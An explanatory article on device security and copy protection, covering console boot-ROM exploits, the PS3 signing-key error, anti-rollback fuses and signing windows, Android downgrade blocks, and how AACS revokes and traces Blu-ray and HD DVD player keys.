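The ReSwitched researcher Temkin, quoted by Security Affairs, said Nvidia could make small corrections to the Tegra boot ROM in the factory, but not once a device had left it. Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) reports that by July 2018 the Switch hacker SciresM was hearing of new consoles that resisted the exploit. These consoles came with old firmware that had a different flaw, so SciresM advised anyone who wanted a hacked Switch not to update the firmware.

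By then, Nintendo had sold many consoles with the original chip. Dobush (2018), in *Nintendo Wants to Re-Energize the Switch With a New Model in 2019*, reports sales of nearly 20 million in the first 15 months and a target of 20 million for the financial year ending in March 2019.

Suppose 20 million vulnerable consoles are in use when the corrected chip arrives, the company then sells 20 million corrected ones every year, and 10 percent of all consoles in use break or fall out of use each year. The 10 percent figure is invented, and real sales would not stay constant for ten years.

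| Years after the correction | Vulnerable consoles in use | All consoles in use | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 20 million | 100% |
| 1 | 18 million | 38 million | 47% |
| 5 | 11.8 million | 94 million | 13% |
| 10 | 7 million | 137 million | 5% |

The share of consoles that are vulnerable falls quickly because the company keeps selling new consoles, but the number of vulnerable consoles falls much more slowly, taking about six and a half years to halve.

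If these were phones, the share that is still vulnerable would matter most to a thief, who has to take whichever phone he can get. After five years, about one stolen phone in eight would be vulnerable. Somebody who wants to hack his own console can look for an old one, so he cares only whether any are still for sale. People who want the flaw are also likely to look after their old consoles, so the number of vulnerable consoles would fall more slowly than the table shows.

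Phone owners can protect themselves by buying a newer model. The Hacker News advises organisations to replace A12 and A13 devices in sensitive roles first, and to control where people plug in the rest. For most people the risk is too small to justify the cost, since an attacker needs physical access to the phone and special hardware.

Console makers can't expect hackers to replace a vulnerable console, but they can make a hacked one less useful. SciresM warned that playing pirated games online could get a Switch user banned from Nintendo's network. Such a ban does little to stop people who play copied games offline.

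### Keys that decrypt and keys that sign

The PlayStation 3's boot code checked signatures, but Sony made a mistake in producing them that let outsiders calculate its private key. The fail0verflow members bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) explained this in *Console Hacking 2010*.

Each signature consists of two numbers, R and S. Sony calculated S from the formula

S = (e + kR) / m

where e is a fingerprint of the program, k is the private key, and m is a number that should be random and different each time. R depends only on m. An outsider who has the program and its signature knows e, R and S, which gives him one equation with two unknowns, so he can't find k. But Sony used the same m every time. A second signature then provides a second equation with the same two unknowns, and anyone can solve the pair.

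For example, suppose R is 2 in both signatures. One program has e = 10 and S = 8, and another has e = 4 and S = 6. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2 = 6/m, so m is 3. Putting this into the first equation gives 8 = (10 + 2k)/3, so k is 7. Real signatures use enormous numbers and a different kind of division, but the algebra is the same.

A few days after the talk, the hacker GeoHot published the console's root key. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011), the key let anyone sign code so that it appeared to come from Sony. Such code passes the signature check, so it doesn't need an exploit at every start. Sony could still update later links in the boot chain, such as the kernel, but it could not update or revoke two of the loaders at the start. bushing and colleagues considered the chain broken for every console already sold.

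The group extracted keys for decrypting Sony's code before they found the private key. The decryption keys let them read the code, but they needed the private key to sign their own programs. Many reports about the PlayStation 5 missed this difference.

On 31 December 2025, reports began to circulate that the PlayStation 5's ROM keys had leaked. Harper wrote in HotHardware's *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* that the console had "essentially been cracked". Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* more cautiously called the leak alleged.

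Both articles rely on a single source, The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked*. KitGuru's *BootRom keys for PS5 leak, enabling custom firmware, emulation and piracy* cites HotHardware. TechSpot refers to several reputable sources, but it too follows The CyberSec Guru's account, which traces the leak to two X users, one who posted information about the keys and another who backed him up. TechSpot adds that the keys were circulating on a wiki for PlayStation 5 developers. This makes a complete invention less likely, but neither TechSpot nor Tom's Hardware describes an independent test of the keys, and Sony had made no statement when Tom's Hardware published its article.

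Even if the keys are genuine, they probably don't let anyone sign code for the console. A console needs a decryption key to read its encrypted bootloader, so Sony must put one in the chip, where a skilled attacker may be able to extract it. The console never needs the private signing key, which can stay at Sony. TechSpot says that the leaked keys verify signatures rather than decrypt code. If so, they are even less useful, because a key for verifying signatures cannot create them. Gfinity Esports' *The PS5 Inches Closer to a Full Jailbreak* notes that the keys alone do not allow unauthorised code or custom firmware.

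MITRE describes a line of Siemens industrial controllers that all contain the same secret material. Anyone who obtains it from one controller can decrypt, alter and re-encrypt firmware that the others will accept. TechSpot and Tom's Hardware give no reason to think that the PlayStation 5 works this way.

Decryption keys can still help an attacker read the bootloader and look for programming errors. Sony can fix errors in code it can update, for owners who accept updates, but an error in the boot ROM would stay in every console with that chip. It is unclear how much the leak helps attackers, since hackers may already have been able to read some of the console's code. *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a report that fail0verflow claimed in November 2021 to have root keys for decrypting the console's firmware.

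### Breaking correct code by disturbing the chip

An attacker who holds the device can use fault injection, which may not require a programming error or a key. He physically disturbs the chip, for example by briefly interrupting its power, so that it skips an instruction or executes it wrongly. If the chip skips the right instruction, correct code can behave as though it had a flaw.

Markus Gaasedelen used this method on Microsoft's original Xbox One, released in 2013, and presented the result at the RE//verse conference in 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* calls it the first successful attack on the console's boot ROM. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage describing a complete compromise, which lets attackers run unsigned code at every level and decrypt games.

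The attack needs two precisely timed faults during the same startup. Each works about 1 percent of the time, so both succeed in about one attempt in 10,000. At a hypothetical rate of one restart every ten seconds, success would take about 28 hours on average. Microsoft cannot see the failed attempts or lock the attacker out after repeated failures. Finding the right timing took far longer, with campaigns of about 100,000 to several million restarts.

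The attack is still hard to repeat. Particle.news' *Voltage-Glitch Hack Cracks the Original 2013 Xbox One’s Boot ROM* reports that it requires soldering and does not affect the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X. The faults leave the boot ROM unchanged, so they have to be repeated each time the console starts. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the attack as impractical for wide use. A simpler version may follow, but by 2026 Microsoft had had more than a decade to sell games for the console.

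### Why some consoles last longer

Microsoft designed the Xbox One to resist tampering by its owner. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk that Microsoft published, Chen (2019) explains that the console treats all data from its disk, flash storage and even main memory as untrusted, because the owner could alter any of it. Chen said that hackers had modified every earlier console to run pirated games, but that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had lasted almost six years. The claim held up better for the Xbox One than for the PlayStation 4, since Harper mentions hacked PlayStation 4 Pros.

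According to the abstract of Gaasedelen's RE//verse talk *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft protected each layer of the console's software separately and changed the keys between versions. A hacker who broke one version could not use that break to decrypt or run later updates and games. The boot ROM was the only critical code that Microsoft could not replace in this way, and it contained only about 19 kilobytes of code. Microsoft's engineers could review so little code very closely, and they added random delays to make it harder for physical attackers to time the faults they induced.

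A console may also last a long time because few capable people try to break it. bushing and colleagues compared how long hackers had taken to break a dozen or so devices. The PlayStation 3 lasted about four years. They had no figure for the PlayStation 2, but every other device was broken within about 12 months, and the iPad in a day. They argued that hackers usually break a device to run Linux or their own programs, and that pirates then use the results. Sony had allowed Linux on the PlayStation 3 until it released a slimmer model without this option in 2009. By the group's count, hackers broke the console 12 months later.

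The group had a reason to favour this explanation, since its members wanted Linux back. But its discoveries support the view that four years without a successful hack were weak evidence of Sony's security, because Sony's signing mistake was basic. In a comment on Slashdot (2010), marcan wrote that hackers had known almost nothing about the PlayStation 3 about ten months earlier. According to another comment in the same discussion, anyone who noticed the repeated number could calculate the key almost immediately.

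Microsoft's design, including the decision to put so little code where no update could reach it, probably explains most of the Xbox One's security record, and low interest in hacking it explains less. TweakTown says that many players preferred the PlayStation 4, which may have reduced the demand for a hack, but it also reports numerous failed attempts over the years. When Gaasedelen succeeded, he had to build new tools and defeat several protections, whereas the PlayStation 3 hackers could use simple algebra once they had decrypted Sony's code.

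## Blocking old firmware: fuses, signing windows and forced updates

When a console maker fixes a flaw in updatable software, an owner who wants to keep the flaw can decline the update, or install it and go back to the old version later. Going back would normally work because the old version's signature is still valid. To prevent this, the maker needs a way to block software it once signed.

The benefit of blocking downgrades depends on when hackers publish an exploit. Suppose a maker has sold a million consoles, and a year after it fixed a flaw, 2 percent of them still run the old version. If somebody then publishes an exploit for the flaw, all million consoles are open to it if owners can reinstall the old version, but only 20,000 are if they can't. With downgrades blocked, an owner can use the exploit only if he turned down the update before he knew he would gain anything by it.

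Blocking old firmware requires a record of which versions are too old. If this were kept in ordinary storage, an owner could restore an earlier copy, so makers keep the record either in the chip, in a form that nobody can reverse, or on their own servers.

### Fuses that count versions

The Nintendo Switch keeps a count by electrically burning out fuses, tiny parts of the chip that nobody can restore. Switchbrew's *Fuses* (2024), a page from a wiki about the console's inner workings, lists the number of burned fuses expected for each firmware version: one for 1.0.0, two for 2.0.0 and three for 3.0.0. When the console starts, the installed version's bootloader compares the number of burned fuses with the expected number.

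| Fuses already burned | Version 1.0.0 (expects 1) | Version 2.0.0 (expects 2) | Version 3.0.0 (expects 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts | Burns one more, restarts, then starts | Burns two more, restarts, then starts |
| 2 | Does not start | Starts | Burns one more, restarts, then starts |
| 3 | Does not start | Does not start | Starts |

Suppose a console running version 1.0.0 has one burned fuse, and its owner saves a full copy of its storage. He then installs 3.0.0, whose bootloader burns two more fuses. Restoring the saved copy brings back the old bootloader but does not reset the fuses, so the old bootloader counts three burned fuses instead of one and stops. Because the old version's bootloader does the counting, Nintendo had to include the check from the first release.

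Nintendo does not raise the required number of blown fuses with every release. Versions 17.0.0 to 18.1.0 all expect 19, so the fuses do not stop an owner from moving between them. JonLuca (2018), in *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses*, estimated that the chip had room for 32. The documentation of FuseCheck, a hobbyist tool for reading the fuses, lists up to 22 in use as of version 21.0.0 and describes the remaining capacity as plentiful. The chip maker Microchip describes a larger counter, with 255 steps, that sets the oldest firmware revision a device will accept.

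Nintendo treats the consoles it supplies to game developers differently. According to Switchbrew's list, these have expected only one burned fuse in every version since 3.0.0, so developers can go back to almost any earlier release. Nintendo presumably allows this so they can test games on old versions, which suggests that downgrading has legitimate uses.

The fuse check also has a weakness, because the bootloader performs it and runs only after the boot ROM. On early Switches with the USB flaw in the boot ROM, an owner can start the console in recovery mode and run their own code before any bootloader has counted the fuses, as JonLuca explained in a note added in 2020. Burning more fuses does not prevent this.

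### Apple's signing windows

Apple keeps its record on a server. An iPhone can install a version of iOS only if Apple approves the installation at the time. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, the phone sends fingerprints of each part of the software to be installed, its own identification number, and a newly generated random number. The server looks for the fingerprints in a list of versions that Apple currently permits. If it finds them, it adds the phone's identification number, signs the result and sends it back. If Apple has taken the version off the list, the server doesn't sign it and the installation fails.

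At every start, the phone checks that its stored software and identification number match what Apple signed. An approved old version copied from another phone fails this check.

The random number stops the phone's owner from reusing an old approval on the same phone. Suppose the phone generates 5812 (the real numbers are much longer), and Apple approves installing a firmware version for that phone and that number. The owner saves the approval. A month later, when Apple no longer approves that version, he tries to install it again with the saved approval. The phone has now generated 3077, so it rejects the approval made for 5812.

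Apple introduced the random number with iOS 5 in 2011. Until then, the approval for a given phone and version was the same every time, so owners could save it while Apple was still signing that version and later have a computer send it to the phone in place of Apple's reply. Some owners still save approvals, but they now also need an exploit that lets them set the number. Even then, the installation may fail because the software in the phone's Secure Enclave doesn't work with the older iOS.

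The signing window is the period during which Apple approves a given version, and it is often short. Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 and stopped signing iOS 26.6.2 a week later, as MacRumors' *You Can No Longer Downgrade From iOS 27 to iOS 26* (2026) reports. Apple had released iOS 26.6.2 on 8 September, so users had 13 days to install it. Mendes (2026), in *iPhone users running iOS 27 can no longer downgrade to iOS 26*, explains that Apple signs only a few versions at a time because older ones often contain flaws that later updates fixed.

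Apple seems to allow downgrades for about a week after a new iOS release. heise online's *Discontinued* reports that in 2025 Apple blocked downgrades from iOS 26 to iOS 18 exactly one week after release, which left owners who disliked the new design stuck with it. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.5 won’t let users downgrade to prior update any longer*, Apple usually leaves the window open long enough to see whether the new version has serious problems. Attackers can also use that week to return to a version with an old flaw, so a longer window would help them as well as owners with a faulty update.

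Phones already running the old version keep working after the window closes, because Apple's server takes part in installations but not in ordinary starts. They also stay exposed to any flaw in that version. An owner who has left the old version can't return to it. If something goes wrong on a phone that still runs it, the owner may have to reinstall, and can then install only a version Apple still signs. An owner keeping an old iOS for the sake of an exploit could lose it after a single failed experiment.

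Apple can also stop signing iOS versions that are many years old. *Apple stops signing iOS versions for several older iPhones and iPads* (Mendes, 2026) reports that in July owners of some older devices could no longer restore them to several old versions of iOS.

Security probably isn't Apple's only reason for blocking downgrades. Apple released iOS 26.7 on the same day as iOS 27, for people who preferred to stay on the older system. iPhoneItalia's *Hai installato iOS 27?* explains that a phone still on iOS 26 can install iOS 26.7, but a phone on iOS 27 can't go back to it, because Apple has not published the file needed for a full restore. Given its release date, iOS 26.7 presumably contains the current security fixes. Apple may just not want the work of supporting people who switch back and forth between versions.

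A signing server gives the maker more choice than a fuse does. Apple can block one version while allowing another, and it can unblock a version it blocked by mistake. A fuse can't be reset once it is burned, but it works without a network, whereas an iPhone needs a connection to Apple for every update or reinstallation. Owners therefore depend on Apple to keep the server running for as long as they want to be able to repair their phones' software.

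### Withholding new games and online services

Neither method affects an owner who never installs the update. The fuses stay as they were, and an iPhone that installs nothing needs no approval. To persuade these owners to update, a console maker has to withhold new games, downloads from its online shop, or online play.

A hacked console can report a false firmware version, so instead of relying on that report, a maker can encrypt each new game with a key that only recent firmware contains. An owner on old firmware can buy or copy the game, but his console can't decrypt it until somebody extracts the new key. The maker can also put the required update on a game's disc or cartridge, so even an owner without an internet connection has to choose between the new game and the old firmware.

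He loses little by skipping the update at first, because he can still play everything released before it. He loses more with each new game that he wants and can't play. His loss can't exceed the price of a second console, though, because he can keep one on the old version and update the other. Once the maker stops releasing games for the console, it has no new ones to withhold.

If the boot ROM is flawed, the owner doesn't have to refuse the update. JonLuca quotes advice from a Switch hacking site that the USB flaw lets early consoles run modified software on all current and future firmware, though hackers usually need to adapt that software after an update. The owner of such a console can install the latest version, play the latest games and still run copied ones. Nintendo can do little except ban the console from its online services.

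A ban works because the services run on the maker's own servers, so the owner can't change the list of consoles they admit, even if he can change anything in his console. If the maker bans the console itself instead of an account, the ban also affects anyone who later buys it second-hand. But the maker has to detect the modification first, and it can't do that if the console never connects.

Google's Play Integrity service tells an app, such as a banking app, whether the phone it runs on appears to be in its original state. *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept*, from Germany's interior ministry (BMI), notes that the strictest verdict also requires a security patch from the last 12 months. A company can use this verdict to keep phones without a recent patch out of its app. The limit is far more lenient than Apple's one-week window, since a phone missing 11 months of fixes can still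 pass. A stricter limit would probably lock out many honest owners whose phone makers are slow to release patches.

### What Pixel and OnePlus owners lost

Android makers have for years used anti-rollback measures, which block older software versions. Android Authority reports that Google first used them on Pixel phones with the Pixel 6, to stop owners from going back from Android 13 to Android 12. Google also blocked older versions on the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 in May 2025, and on the Pixel 10 a year later, according to 9to5Google's *Pixel 10’s May 2026 update prevents you from installing older Android versions* (2026). Google said in its 2025 notice that it did this because earlier versions of the bootloader were vulnerable.

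The updates clashed with another safety feature, the Pixel's practice of keeping two copies of its system software in separate slots. A new version goes into the inactive slot, and if it fails to start, the phone falls back to the other copy. After the May update, that other copy still has the old bootloader, which the phone will no longer accept. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* warns that if somebody then installs a build in the active slot and it fails to start, the phone tries the old copy and becomes unbootable. Google tells people to start the phone once on the new version and then install the same version again, so that both slots have a usable copy.

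Most Pixel owners are unlikely to run into the problem, because an ordinary update overwrites the inactive slot, including its old bootloader. Developers and enthusiasts who install builds by hand are at greater risk. Android Authority reports user complaints that a Pixel can become unusable in some recovery states.

OnePlus, a Chinese phone maker, caused a bigger dispute in January 2026. 9to5Google reproduces a forum warning that new firmware on the OnePlus 13, 13T and 15 burned a fuse, and that installing any earlier version, or a custom ROM built before the change, would permanently disable the phone. A custom ROM is a version of Android made by someone other than the manufacturer. The unofficial tools people used to revive dead phones would also stop working, according to the warning. Android Authority reported that an owner could undo the change only by replacing the motherboard.

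Android Authority objected that downgrading had been the owner's safety net. A new version may drain the battery, include a graphics driver that doesn't work with some programs, or remove a feature the owner liked. JonLuca had made the broader complaint that the Switch's maker permanently alters consoles customers have already bought, in order to stop them from changing the consoles themselves.

OnePlus responded that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades to strengthen security and would restore them in its next routine update, according to Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026). The company told customers who needed an older version sooner to contact its after-sales service. Its statement also covered phones sold outside China, which reporters had earlier thought were unaffected.

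A burned fuse may block downgrades only temporarily. OnePlus could allow them again without reversing the fuse by re-releasing an older system with a bootloader that carries the new security version. According to droidwinom, a small Android site, OnePlus withdrew its downgrade packages and then began releasing packages again. That would be consistent with this approach, but it is thin evidence.

OnePlus did not say which threat the change was meant to address. Android Authority mentions an unconfirmed claim that thieves could use a flaw in older firmware to wipe a stolen phone and sell it as fully functional. If that is true, most owners benefit from the change, since thieves could otherwise install the old firmware on any phone they stole. The fuse also stops owners from installing older firmware, because the phone has no way to distinguish them from thieves.

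The case for blocking old versions is therefore strongest when the flaw is in the bootloader and could help a thief, as Google's notice implies. It is much weaker when the old version is merely older. Even in the strong case, the maker doesn't have to disable the phone. It could have the phone check each version before installing it and reject any that it can't start, at least when the owner uses the official tools. Samsung's phones also have a fuse, which burns when the owner unlocks the bootloader, but Android Authority says the phones usually keep working afterwards. OnePlus could also have warned its customers in advance, as Google did on its developer page, instead of explaining the change after phones had stopped working.

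## Revoking player keys on Blu-ray and HD DVD discs

A console maker can put new firmware on a game disc, so that anyone who wants to play the game has to accept the update. Film studios had a harder problem, because a disc player might never connect to a network and its owner might never install anything. So the studios adopted a system for high-definition discs that puts updates on the film discs themselves. If hackers extract a player's keys, the studios can encrypt later films so that those keys can't decrypt them.

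A group of companies that included Disney, Sony, Intel and Microsoft developed the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) for Blu-ray and HD DVD, two rival successors to the DVD. Their licensing body, AACS LA, issues keys to player makers and decides which keys to revoke. A revoked key cannot unlock discs made later.

### From a player's keys to the film

A player uses several keys in sequence to show a film. According to AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS)* (2012), the maker loads each player with a secret set of device keys at the factory. The studio encrypts the film with a title key and stores that key on the disc in encrypted form. The player needs the media key to decrypt the title key.

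Every disc carries a media key block, which contains copies of the media key, each encrypted with a different processing key. The player uses its device keys to compute one of these processing keys and decrypts the matching copy of the media key. It can then unlock the title key and decrypt the film. During this process, the player also reads an identifier that disc burners can't reproduce, so copying the encrypted data onto a blank disc does not produce a playable disc.

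The damage from a leak depends on which key the hackers have.

| Leaked key | What it opens | What AACS LA can do |
|---|---|---|
| Title key | One film, for anyone who has the disc | Nothing for discs already sold |
| Processing key | Every disc whose key block uses it | Stop using it in new key blocks |
| Device keys | Every disc the player could open | Exclude the player from new key blocks |

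The older DVD scheme, CSS, gave every player of a given model the same keys, as Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005) points out. Under AACS, each player can have its own set, so AACS LA can revoke one player's keys without affecting others of the same model.

### Excluding one player out of eight

One way to exclude a player is to give every player its own key and put a separate copy of the media key on the disc for each player that may still use it. AACS has room for about two billion players, so at 16 bytes a copy, the key block would take up 34 gigabytes, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc holds.

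*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) describes a much more compact method, called the subset-difference method, which AACS uses. It arranges the players at the bottom of a tree. With eight players, the tree has four pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), which join into two halves (1–4 and 5–8), which join at the top. Each processing key belongs to a group of the form "everyone under this branch, except everyone under that smaller branch". To exclude some players, AACS LA finds groups that cover all the others and encrypts one copy of the media key for each group.

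| Excluded players | Groups that cover the rest | Encrypted copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–8 except 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 6 | 1–4 except 3; 5–8 except 6 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 1–8 except 3–4 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1–2 except 1; 3–4 except 3; 1–8 except 1–4 | 3 |

Excluding r players never takes more than 2r − 1 copies, however many players exist. In the last row, excluding two players takes the maximum of three copies. The average is lower, at 1.28 copies per excluded player according to AACS LA, so excluding 1,000 players would take about 20 kilobytes.

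For this to work, player 3 must be able to compute the processing key for every group it belongs to, but not the one for "1–8 except 3". AACS LA achieves this with a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. AACS LA starts with a random number at the top of the tree. From the number at each branch, the function produces a number for the left branch below, another for the right branch below, and the processing key for the group that leaves out the current branch. Anyone who has the number for a branch can compute everything below it, but nothing above it.

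Player 3 receives the numbers for the branches beside its own path, which are the half 5–8, the pair 1–2 and player 4. From these it can compute the key for any group that leaves out some of those players. It cannot compute the keys that leave out player 3, the pair 3–4 or the half 1–4, because it has no numbers for the branches on its own path. Every other player can compute the key for "1–8 except 3".

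Player 3 also needs two numbers for groups within 1–4, one for groups within its own pair, and one key for discs that exclude nobody. That makes seven stored keys, from which it can compute the 17 processing keys it might need. In general, for N players, each one stores

½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1

keys. For two billion players this comes to 497 keys, or about 8 kilobytes, which is little enough for a cheap player.

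### Old discs keep the old key block

A new key block protects only the discs that a factory presses with it. If hackers take the keys from player 3 in March and AACS LA excludes that player from discs pressed from June onward, the keys still open every disc made before June, because nobody can change what is on those discs. Re-pressing an older film with the new key block doesn't help much, since a hacker needs only one copy from the earlier batch.

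AACS can affect the use of old discs on computers in one way. A disc drive and a player program identify themselves to each other before the drive sends certain data. The drive keeps a list of revoked programs in permanent memory, and a newer disc can update that list. The drive can then refuse to work with a revoked program, whichever disc is in it. A hacker can avoid this by keeping a drive that has never read a newer disc, or by modifying a drive.

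### What happened in 2006 to 2008

The first discs went on sale in April 2006. On 26 December, someone using the name muslix64 published a program that decrypted HD DVD films for anyone who supplied the keys. He said he had found keys in a computer's memory while player software was running. The software has to put its keys in memory to use them, and the computer's owner can usually find a way to read that memory. By mid-January 2007, other people were finding and sharing title keys for individual films.

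On 11 February a hacker called arnezami published a processing key. *AACS*, a series of blog posts by Ed Felten and Alex Halderman at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why this was so damaging. All the discs they had seen used the same set of 512 processing keys, so any one of those keys could open every disc. AACS LA could have used different sets on different discs, which would have forced arnezami to extract and publish many keys. Later that month hackers also published device keys from WinDVD, a program for playing discs on a computer.

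AACS LA announced on 16 April that it was revoking keys. Its chairman, Michael Ayers, told Fox News that WinDVD's maker had updated the program to block access to its inner workings. Because the copies of the program had the same keys, AACS LA could not exclude only the hackers' copies. WinDVD's owner warned customers that they would need to install a free patch to keep playing high-definition discs. The revocation did not affect standalone players, in which nobody had yet found a problem.

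AACS LA also sent legal letters to websites that had published the processing key. When the news site Digg deleted posts containing the key on 1 May, users reposted it so many times that Digg stopped deleting the posts. Within days, hundreds of thousands of web pages included the key.

The first discs with the new key block were due in shops on 22 May, 100 days after arnezami's post. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* attributes much of the delay to a contract that required AACS LA to give player makers 90 days' notice before excluding their keys. Even without the notice, making and shipping the discs would have taken at least several weeks.

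Customers who got the discs a few days early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked. But SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, had already released an update that could copy the new discs. It had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked all the published keys. On 23 May, a day after the discs were due in shops, someone posted the next processing key in an anonymous comment on the Princeton blog.

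The revocation worked as intended but gained the studios almost nothing. The Princeton researchers expected AACS LA to identify SlySoft's key by examining the program, but replacing the key would take another 90 days. At that rate, four secret keys would last SlySoft about a year.

The time attackers needed varied more in later rounds. Posts on SlySoft's forum indicate that the company needed five days to get past a key block from April 2008 and no time for one from August. Two more key blocks appeared that September and October, and hackers published processing keys for them only about six months later. SlySoft may have been able to copy discs with those key blocks sooner, since it didn't need to publish a key. In slides from the Chaos Computer Club's 2007 congress, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said that SlySoft was breaking key blocks faster than AACS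 LA could update them.

Hardware players were harder targets. According to the EFF, they need additional data from the disc that ordinary computer drives don't read, so their keys would not work in a copying program on a computer. Still, Independent Security Evaluators warned in 2005, before the first AACS disc went on sale, that excluding single players would achieve little once hackers had a repeatable method for a whole model, because they could buy another one and extract its keys too. AACS LA would then have to exclude every player of that model, including those of honest customers. WinDVD's customers experienced a mild version of this. Independent Security Evaluators was reviewing Kocher and colleagues' film-specific security code as an extra layer on top of AACS, and concluded that the two together would often protect films better than AACS alone.

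Excluding players would no longer help if hackers obtained the secrets AACS LA uses to generate everyone's keys, as later happened with HDCP, the encryption for video cables.

### Finding out whose keys leaked

Before AACS LA can exclude a player, it has to know which one the attacker broke into. This is easy if he publishes the device keys. But he could keep them secret and run a website where visitors upload the key information from their discs and receive title keys in return. Such a site is a decryption oracle. An oracle is a system that answers queries and may leak information about a secret through its answers.

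Princeton CITP describes how AACS LA could use the site to trace its owner's keys. AACS LA invents a disc, creates key information for it that only half of all players can decrypt, and uploads that information to the site. Whether or not the site returns a title key, the result rules out half of the players. The next upload halves the remainder. Starting from two billion players, 31 uploads are enough to identify one.

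The site's owner can make it harder to identify the compromised player by combining keys from several players, refusing anything that doesn't match a real disc, or serving only people he trusts. But AACS LA doesn't always need to identify the player. It only needs to find a key block that every uncompromised player can decrypt and the site can't, and then use that key block on new discs.

AACS LA can also trace a player from a pirated film. The studio makes several slightly different versions of some scenes about a second long, and a player's keys let it decrypt only one version of each. The combination of versions in a pirated copy shows which players could have produced it. If each film had 1,024 distinguishable combinations (an invented figure), three pirated films from the same player would narrow two billion players down to about two, and a fourth would probably identify the player.

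Independent Security Evaluators estimated that AACS would need four to six films from the same player to trace it. A pirate could therefore buy a new player every few films to avoid being traced. The pirate could also cut out the marked scenes, which would shorten the film by only 10 to 30 seconds, or mix output from several players to make tracing harder.

AACS LA hardly used these methods at first. In February 2007 Felten wrote that no disc he had seen or heard of contained the alternative scenes. Because all the discs used the same 512 processing keys, arnezami's key narrowed the search only to about 0.2 percent of players. Felten was puzzled that the companies had paid to build tracing into every player and then not used it. One likely reason is that they didn't need it yet, since hackers were openly discussing which programs they had taken keys from.

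### Why an attacker keeps a stolen key secret

Publishing a player's keys gives everyone access to all existing discs, but it also lets AACS LA identify which player to exclude. An attacker who publishes only title keys, a few films at a time, may be able to continue doing so for much longer.

AACS LA may choose to leave an attacker alone after identifying his player, as Princeton CITP explains. Once it excludes the player, he has no reason to keep the device keys secret, and publishing them would let others decrypt every older disc. As an invented example, suppose his leaks cost the studios $2 million a month and he would need three months to break into another player. Excluding him would save $6 million. If publishing the keys would cost the studios $10 million in sales of older films he has not yet leaked, they would lose more than they saved. His leaks would have to cost more than about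 $3.3 million a month before excluding him was worthwhile.

Readers of the blog objected that films earn most of their money soon after release, so the studios would give up old films to protect new ones. That seems right for a catalogue of mostly old films. AACS LA did not face the choice in spring 2007, because the hackers had already published their keys. SlySoft's reason for secrecy was simpler, since it sold a product that had to keep working.

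### Felten's model of the contest

Felten turned the contest into a formula. In his model, described in another Princeton CITP post, attackers break into a new player at random times, on average every C weeks. A film's protected sales are highest on release and then decline exponentially over a commercial lifetime of L weeks. When attackers use a new key, they open all existing discs, and AACS LA then excludes that key from all future ones. The studios keep a share of roughly

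C / (C + L)

of what AACS could have earned them.

The formula is easiest to derive for an attacker who uses each key as soon as he has it. A film that has been out for t weeks earns at a rate proportional to e^(−t/L). The chance that nobody has used a new key since the film came out is e^(−t/C). Multiplying the two and adding up over all weeks gives a share of C/(C + L). Felten found that the attacker does better by waiting until enough new films have come out since the last revocation, but the share is still approximately the same.

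He had no good data for C or L, but he guessed that C would be weeks in the long run and L would be months. If C is 3 weeks and L is 20 weeks, the studios keep 3/23, or 13 percent.

The record from 2007 suggests that even this was optimistic. The first break took about 36 weeks from the first discs, but SlySoft had its next key ready before the new discs were in the shops. Felten's model also assumes that AACS LA can replace a key immediately. If it takes D weeks, all films released in that time are open from the first day, and only a fraction C/(C + D) come out while the protection works. The share falls to

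C/(C + D) × C/(C + L)

if the attackers start looking for the next key only when the new discs appear. The table uses a delay of 13 weeks, which is about 90 days.

| Average weeks between breaks (C) | Commercial lifetime in weeks (L) | Share kept with immediate revocation | Share kept with a 13-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 13% | 2% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 9% |
| 26 | 20 | 57% | 38% |
| 26 | 3 | 90% | 60% |

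Some of Felten's readers thought L should be much shorter. One pointed to a sales chart on which no DVD had lasted more than five weeks, and suggested a value of two or three. Independent Security Evaluators also believed piracy did the most financial damage in the first few weeks. If they were right, AACS could protect a good part of a film's value even though hackers always broke it eventually, but AACS LA would have to replace keys much faster than its contracts allowed.

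Studios do worse when attackers hold keys in reserve. SlySoft kept at least one, though Felten thought attackers would rarely have spares. A stock of keys lets attackers use a new one at regular intervals instead of whenever they happen to find one. If they do this exactly every three weeks, the studios' share in the first row falls from 13 to 7 percent, even with immediate revocation. The average interval is the same, but no film benefits from an unusually long gap.

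### How much the leaks cost

Felten's percentages are shares of what he calls the marginal value of protection, which is the studios' revenue if nobody could break AACS minus their revenue if AACS had no effect. The studios may lose most of this value without losing much money. If it were, hypothetically, 2 percent of disc sales, losing 87 percent of it would reduce sales by 1.7 percent.

The amount was probably small, at least in 2007. A title key is useless without the disc or a copy of its data. Decrypted films were very large files for the time, and few people could conveniently store or burn them. Hackers had broken CSS years earlier, yet the studios were still selling DVDs. Felten even considered that the amount might be negative, because AACS also blocked paying customers from watching their films. He and Halderman could not play their own HD DVDs on their computers, because AACS did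 not accept their video cards.

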